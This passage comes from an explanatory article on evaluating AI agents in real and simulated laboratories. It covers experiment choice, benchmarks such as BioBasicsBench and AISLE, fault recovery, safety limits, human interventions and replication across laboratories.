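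Grading agents against a laboratory's own decision is also questionable. The laboratory may have chosen an experiment because it already had the materials or a colleague knew the technique. An agent that proposes an equally good alternative then loses marks, and since nobody ran that alternative, the records can't show that it was worse. The laboratory's decisions do reflect real constraints, which invented exercises often leave out, and biologists checked every task.

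OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a different standard, in which experts write a rubric for each problem. But experts can share blind spots. A stronger method would have several outside scientists rank the options without knowing what the laboratory did, and would give full marks to any option that most of them consider sound.

### Choosing among three experiments

When the evaluator can put numbers on the options, the best choice follows from a calculation. Suppose a laboratory has to find out whether a signal causes cell death or only accompanies it, and both are equally likely at the start. If a test gives the right answer with probability *p* in either case, its expected information in bits is

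$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where a perfect test gives 1 bit and a coin toss gives 0. Suppose also that a right conclusion is worth €50,000 more than a wrong one, and that each week of delay costs €1,000. Guessing is right half the time, so the net value of a test is (*p* − 0.5) × €50,000, minus its price and the cost of the delay.

| Test | Correct | Price | Delay | Information | Bits per €1,000 | Net value |
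|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a marker of the signal | 70% | €500 | 2 days | 0.12 bits | 0.24 | €9,200 |
| Block the signal in cells | 90% | €4,000 | 3 weeks | 0.53 bits | 0.13 | €13,000 |
| Block the signal in animals | 98% | €60,000 | 26 weeks | 0.86 bits | 0.01 | −€62,000 |

The marker test gives the most information per euro and the animal study gives the most overall, but blocking the signal in cells is the best single choice. The marker test becomes better if a week of delay costs more than about €2,400, and the animal study becomes better if a right conclusion is worth more than about €1 million. An evaluator therefore has to tell the agent the cost of delay and the value of a right conclusion, or several answers will be defensible.

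The value of repeating the cheap test depends on how independent its errors are. Nine marker tests run side by side would cost €4,500, and if their errors were independent, the majority result would be right 90% of the time. That would be worth about €15,300, more than any single test. But if the marker rises in dying cells whatever the cause, all nine repeats can give the same wrong answer. An irreversible experiment can also prevent later ones. If the animal study would use up the last of the compound, choosing it first would rule out the other two experiments.

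Agents can need far fewer experiments if they choose ones that separate rival explanations. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses experiments this way and tested it on simulated problems in physics, chemistry and gene regulation. The strongest competing methods needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match its results.

### What a simulator can establish

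Unlike a real greenhouse, a simulator lets the evaluator replay the same year with one thing changed, as Ding and Feng did with the mid-season measurements. It also shows the true value of options the agent never tried, so the evaluator can tell a poor search from a poor final choice. If an agent leaves half its compartments empty or trusts a single lucky reading in a simulator with clear instructions, that is a good reason not to give it a real facility yet.

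A high score is weaker evidence that the agent is ready, because the simulated world may be wrong. SlowLab's greenhouse model failed a check against real climate records because its average temperature error was 2.6°C, above the limit of 2.0°C. The model's assumptions can also change the ranking. When Ding and Feng let more heat pass through the side walls, the baseline's lead over DeepSeek on 16 sites shrank from €5.23 to €2.19, and MiMo slightly overtook the baseline.

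Wen and Liu avoid some of this risk by using published measurements. Five of their six tasks return laboratory measurements, and the sixth uses a model fitted to real data. However, an LLM may have memorized the published results. The agent also can order only experiments in a fixed catalogue and can't order the same one twice, so the tasks don't test whether it repeats experiments when it should.

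Neither approach tests whether an agent can operate the equipment and read the instruments, or what it does when a sample is contaminated, a delivery is late or the best experiment isn't on the list. Wen and Liu plan a version that sends the agent's orders to a physical laboratory. Laboratory time will be too scarce to give every agent a full set of experiments, so they propose giving more of it to the agents that did well on the recorded data.

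## Testing agents on real laboratory equipment

An experiment run by a laboratory robot can fail even when the code is correct. For example, if a pipette tip presses against the bottom of a well, the robot carries out every command but delivers little or no liquid, and the program moves on to the next well. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs would pass this program.

The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes AFMBench, a 2025 test of agents with atomic-force microscopes, which map a surface by moving a very fine probe across it. How well the agents answered questions about the field did not reliably predict how well they worked in the laboratory.

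### From Coscientist to automated laboratories

Coscientist (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first language-model agents to control chemistry equipment. It used GPT-4 to search the web and equipment manuals, write code and operate a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes between containers. When it used the wrong command name for a heating module, it checked the manual and corrected its program. It was only partly autonomous, since people moved the plates by hand. Its six demonstration tasks showed what it could do but did not measure how reliably it would succeed.

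*ABC-Bench* also ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini on a real liquid-handling robot in three experiments, and the assembled DNA had the expected sequences. This is good evidence that the scripts worked, but three experiments are too few to estimate a success rate.

Some laboratories now run overnight without staff. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

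In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported making dozens of new materials within days. The team corrected the paper in January 2026, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A laboratory can run experiments well even when the conclusions drawn from them are wrong, so evaluators should grade the experimental work and the conclusions separately.

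Evaluators need to separate the agent's contribution from the laboratory's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that much of the autonomy in automated laboratories comes from reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments and built-in error handling. Running the same equipment with a fixed script gives a baseline for measuring what the agent adds.

### What physical tool use demands

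An evaluator can test most of the skills that physical work requires by planting a problem and recording what the agent does:

| Requirement | Possible test | Failure that a code-only benchmark would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing an instrument's commands and limits | Set a task whose obvious solution exceeds the robot's reach | Valid code that drives a pipette into a container |
| Tracking samples and stocks | Start with one reagent almost used up | The robot draws air from an empty well |
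| Calibrating | Shift a sensor's zero point before the run | Consistent readings that are all wrong by the same amount |
| Reading images and noisy signals | Supply raw photographs and spectra with known answers | A correct calculation based on a misread image |
| Noticing a silent fault | Make the pipette deliver too little partway through | Wrong results from a run that logged no errors |
| Recovering without ruining the sample | Interrupt the run after the samples are mixed | A restart that uses up the last of the sample |
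| Stopping for a person | Create a hazard that the agent has no authority to handle | The agent continues because retrying is normally harmless |

Google's VERID, a software model of a robot workstation, helps with the first two requirements. It records the position and contents of every container, and runs each set of commands on a copy of that record before the robot moves (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*). In one task, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, and the agent switched to seven tips.

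A silent fault got past the same check. The agent had to dilute four dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time, but most of the dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker per step. The simulation tracks volumes and positions, not how dye settles inside a well. If every step diluted by 1.45 instead of 2, the last well would be

$$\left(\frac{2}{1.45}\right)^{11} \approx 34$$

times too concentrated. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the video and found the cause: the robot was drawing and releasing liquid at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and some tips were partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing across the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. An evaluator should score noticing a fault, diagnosing it and fixing it separately, because this agent managed the first without fully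 managing the second.

The revised run also tested recovery. After the robot had finished all the pipetting, the plate reader reported an error. Because VERID still had a record of what was in each well, the agent could move the plate out, calibrate the empty reader and complete the measurement without preparing new samples. These case studies used only dye and water, and they show that recovery is possible but don't measure how reliable it is.

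*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of runs on simulated instruments. Its benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 physics tasks built from real measurements, such as finding the height of atomic steps on a crystal. Across 1,850 runs in total, ten agents met 70% to 83% of the grading criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them.

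The high measurement scores probably overstate how well these agents would run a real instrument. The simulated instruments mostly replay recorded data and don't drift, so they can't test whether an agent notices that it needs to recalibrate. The measurement session partly explains the low analysis scores. When agents received clean data and only had to analyse them, the share of analysis criteria they met rose by 26 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 46% to 79%. Long conversations and poor choices about what to measure could both have lowered the scores in the full task.

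### One measurement from the agent's code to the result

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, document an agent working on a real instrument in Toronto. The instrument separates a mixture and then measures how each part absorbs light and how heavy its molecules are. People prepared a plate with 28 small wells, 24 containing trial reactions and four serving as controls. The agent had to find out which of six oxidants, used at four different amounts, produced the most of an orange dye. A single measurement goes through these steps:

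| Step | What happens | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent's code names a well, a method and a volume | The agent picks the wrong well or method |
| Limits | Software compares the request with limits that a researcher approved | The limits are wrong, or someone changes them without review |
| Record | A database confirms that the sample exists | The label doesn't match the contents |
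| Instrument computer | A program checks that the instrument is free and the method is allowed | Two users send jobs at once |
| Injection | The instrument draws liquid from the well | It draws too little, or nothing |
| Detection | Sensors record light absorption and mass | An impurity reaches the sensors together with the dye |
| Analysis | The agent identifies the dye's signal and measures its size | It picks the wrong signal, or ranks differences that are only noise |

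The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software checks refused or deferred 12 requests. One refusal stopped the agent from using the instrument before the researcher had given permission, and six stopped it from repeating a call or queuing a well twice. None of the checks could detect a failed injection. Two wells never gave usable data and a third gave a poor sample. The agent flagged all three from the measurements.

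The agent also handled the later steps well. In the weakest reactions, an impurity contributed to the signal, so the agent reported the amount of dye as an upper limit. Potassium permanganate clearly produced the most dye. The next three oxidants each gave about 7% to 8% of its signal, and the measurement uncertainty was about 13% of each value, so Liu and colleagues did not rank them against one another. A separate scripted analysis gave the same ranking, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. However, each reaction ran in only one well, so the study doesn't show how much the result would vary between repeats.

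### Reading raw data in BioBasicsBench

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. In its 100 tasks, agents interpret raw data from routine experiments with biological samples. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because existing ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

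DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press article, describes tasks that come from real experiments and use gels (which sort DNA by size), plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes show why the grading method matters. In one task, it correctly told two patterns on a gel apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Because these errors partly cancel, an agent that missed 20 of 100 colonies and counted 32 empty spots would also be only 12% too high. Asking the agent to mark each colony on the image would reveal both kinds of error.

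BioBasicsBench tests only how well an agent interprets data that someone else collected. It can't show whether the agent would keep a sample from drying out or notice a badly calibrated pipette.

### Grading agents by experiments in two laboratories

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), released two days after BioBasicsBench, does grade agents by physical experiments. Four universities in Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States led the project. Seven models used the same harness to work with automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, which carried out 4,079 experiments. In one set of tasks, the agent had to match a target colour by mixing four to eight ingredients. Most of these tasks allowed 12 rounds of experiments.

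DeepTech深科技 reports these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four ingredients, Sydney | 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
| Eight ingredients | 0 of 54 runs |
| Return to the target after a hidden pipetting fault | 12 of 20 runs |
| Dispensing resin accurately | 86.9% success with thin resin, 32.9% with the thickest |
| Inferring acidity constants from spectra | 12 of 18 for the best model, 2 of 18 for the worst |

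An agent's score against a strict standard is hard to interpret without knowing how often the equipment can meet that standard. If a robot repeating a correct recipe meets the colour standard only 40% of the time, a perfect agent that submits once would also score about 40%. Evaluators should run a known good recipe many times and report its success rate next to the agents' rates.

The pipetting fault directly tests whether agents notice a silent problem. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but treated it as noise and never recovered. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) adds that models tried to compensate for the fault but showed little sign of asking for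 a calibration, as a technician normally would.

Gemini had the best score for physical optimisation but did not recover in any of its three fault tests. The overall recovery rate was 60%, so an average model would fail all three tests about 6% of the time. Gemini's results are a reason to test recovery separately from optimisation, but they are weak evidence that Gemini is worse at recovery.

Scores were much higher in simulation than on physical equipment. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory. Differences in the tasks may explain some of this gap, but the gap is too large for simulation to replace physical testing.

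### Protein design and grading by physical outcome

Physical measurements can replace a judge's opinion about whether an agent's plan was good. In the 36,000-test protein project mentioned earlier, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a jellyfish protein that glows green. OpenAI and the laboratory company Ginkgo Bioworks chose this protein because its glow is a fast and unambiguous signal, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The glow indicates how much working protein a mixture makes, but not whether the agent's explanation is right.

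Designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target gives a similar test. Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, as 机器之心 reports. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met a binding threshold that the experimenters had set in advance:

$$\frac{17}{211} = 8.1\% \quad \text{(95\% interval: about 5\% to 12\%)}$$

The binding rate has to be calculated from only the designs tested, since nobody knows how many of the other 317,789 would bind. Binding is also only an early step, and Anthropic noted that the designs still had to pass tests of biological activity and suitability as drugs.

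Other projects report much higher rates. Delley and colleagues cite campaigns with specialist design programs in which between 60% and more than 80% of the top-ranked designs failed in the laboratory, so the success rate was sometimes as high as 40%. This doesn't show that those programs are better than Claude, because some targets are much easier to bind than others. Suppose two agents are equally good and differ only in which targets they test:

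| Target | Chance that a design binds | Designs tested by agent A | Designs tested by agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| Hard | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Expected success rate | | 24.4% | 7.6% |

Agent A appears three times as good. A lower binding threshold or a stricter filter before the laboratory test would raise the rate in the same misleading way. For a fair comparison, the laboratory has to test designs from both agents against the same targets, with the same threshold and method. It should also test designs that a specialist program produced without an agent, since an agent that merely runs such a program may add nothing. The technicians shouldn't know the source of each design.

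Such tests also need to be fairly large. The laboratory would need about 255 designs from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 8% and 16%. Similar designs tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the number needed.

### Four stages before an agent works alone

An agent should work with cheap or simulated materials before valuable ones. The criteria below are reasonable starting points for a low-risk laboratory. A laboratory that handles dangerous chemicals or irreplaceable samples would need stricter ones.

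| Stage | What the agent does | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Runs the full task on simulated equipment with planted faults | No forbidden action in 300 varied runs, and at least 90% of faults noticed |
| Dry run | Moves the real equipment with empty plates or coloured water | Volumes within the instrument's tolerance, recovery from every planned interruption, and a working emergency stop |
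| Supervised run | Uses real samples, with a person approving each consequential command | No dangerous request in 30 runs, and results that match an independent analysis |
| Unsupervised run | Works within approved limits while a person is on call | Before wider use: no breach of limits, few interventions, and a result that a second laboratory confirms |

Evaluators have to test for rare failures mostly in the simulator. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 clean runs and 1% after 300. Few laboratories can supervise hundreds of runs on real equipment for each new model.

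Like Wen and Liu's tests, *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) draws on real laboratory records. In each of its 52 tasks, an agent designs its own experiments and a second agent simulates the laboratory, producing readings from the records and from calculators built from them. This nearly eliminated readings that contradicted the records, compared with a language model given only the task description. Liu and colleagues more simply replayed their own measurements, releasing the data for each well only when the agent chose it. With eight or more injections, the agent found the best reaction in all 14 simulated campaigns. But the replay covered one plate and could not produce a new spill or blockage.

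The result also depends on the assumptions built into the simulator, as with SlowLab's greenhouse. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to do several weeks of simulated laboratory work without guidance, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so success there would be weak evidence that the model could do the same work in an ordinary laboratory with older instruments.

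Supervision also needs testing, because someone who has approved 200 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. During the dry run, the evaluator can insert a few clearly wrong commands and record how many the supervisor refuses.

### Safety limits

Instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent within safety limits. AISLE included a simulated test in which models were told in advance which results were forbidden. DeepTech深科技 reports that no model ever reached the target without entering a forbidden region. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for simulated optimisation but 24.98 for safety. At least some of these violations came from bad predictions rather than from ignoring the rule. In one run, GLM wrongly predicted that a recipe would be safe, then made the same mistake in the next round.

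Software or hardware outside the agent's control should enforce limits on variables such as temperature, pressure and volume. In live use, the system built by Cai and colleagues asks a person to approve any command that changes an instrument's settings. The checks used by Liu and colleagues block unapproved methods but don't cover whether a mixture is dangerous, so an approved method could still run on a hazardous sample.

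Evaluators should also press the emergency stop during a dry run. Liu and colleagues never used their emergency stop during the physical experiment. Stopping can create a hazard, for example by turning off the cooling while a reaction continues, so evaluators have to check the final state of every device.

### Counting human interventions

A success rate for laboratory work means little without the number of times people helped. An evaluation should count approvals, corrections to the agent's decisions, equipment repairs and rescues separately, and report how much working time they took. If an agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs but a person had to rescue five of those 14, its success rate is 70% with help and 45% without it.

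The experiment in Toronto ran for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. But a person had raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30 shortly after approving it. The interface offered no way to amend the limit, so the change went directly into the database without the usual approval. A log of only the approvals made through the interface would not have included this change.

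Repairing the equipment can affect results more than anything the agent does. Google's Co-Scientist, a Gemini-based system, helped devise a recipe for growing a very thin layered crystal in a furnace. 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026) reports that repeat attempts succeeded 11.5% of the time at first, mainly because oxygen was leaking in. After the researchers cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%. If one agent had used the furnace before the repairs and an equally good one had used it afterward, the second would have succeeded about six times as often. Alternating the agents guards against this, as it does on shared computers, and running a standard recipe every day would reveal the change.

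### Replication in a second laboratory

A result that depends on one furnace or one robot may not hold elsewhere. In AISLE, three runs met the standard on the four-ingredient task in Sydney, and 15 met it on the corresponding task in Singapore. If each site made 54 runs, chance would rarely produce a difference this large, so the equipment or local conditions probably affected the scores.

A second laboratory can test either the agent's discovery or the agent itself. Its staff test the discovery by following the recorded procedure without the agent's help, using new materials and their own calibrated instruments. They test the agent by giving it the same goal and letting it start again with unfamiliar equipment. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, because an agent that works with only one brand of robot can make a sound discovery, and an agent that adapts well can still report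 a false result in both laboratories.
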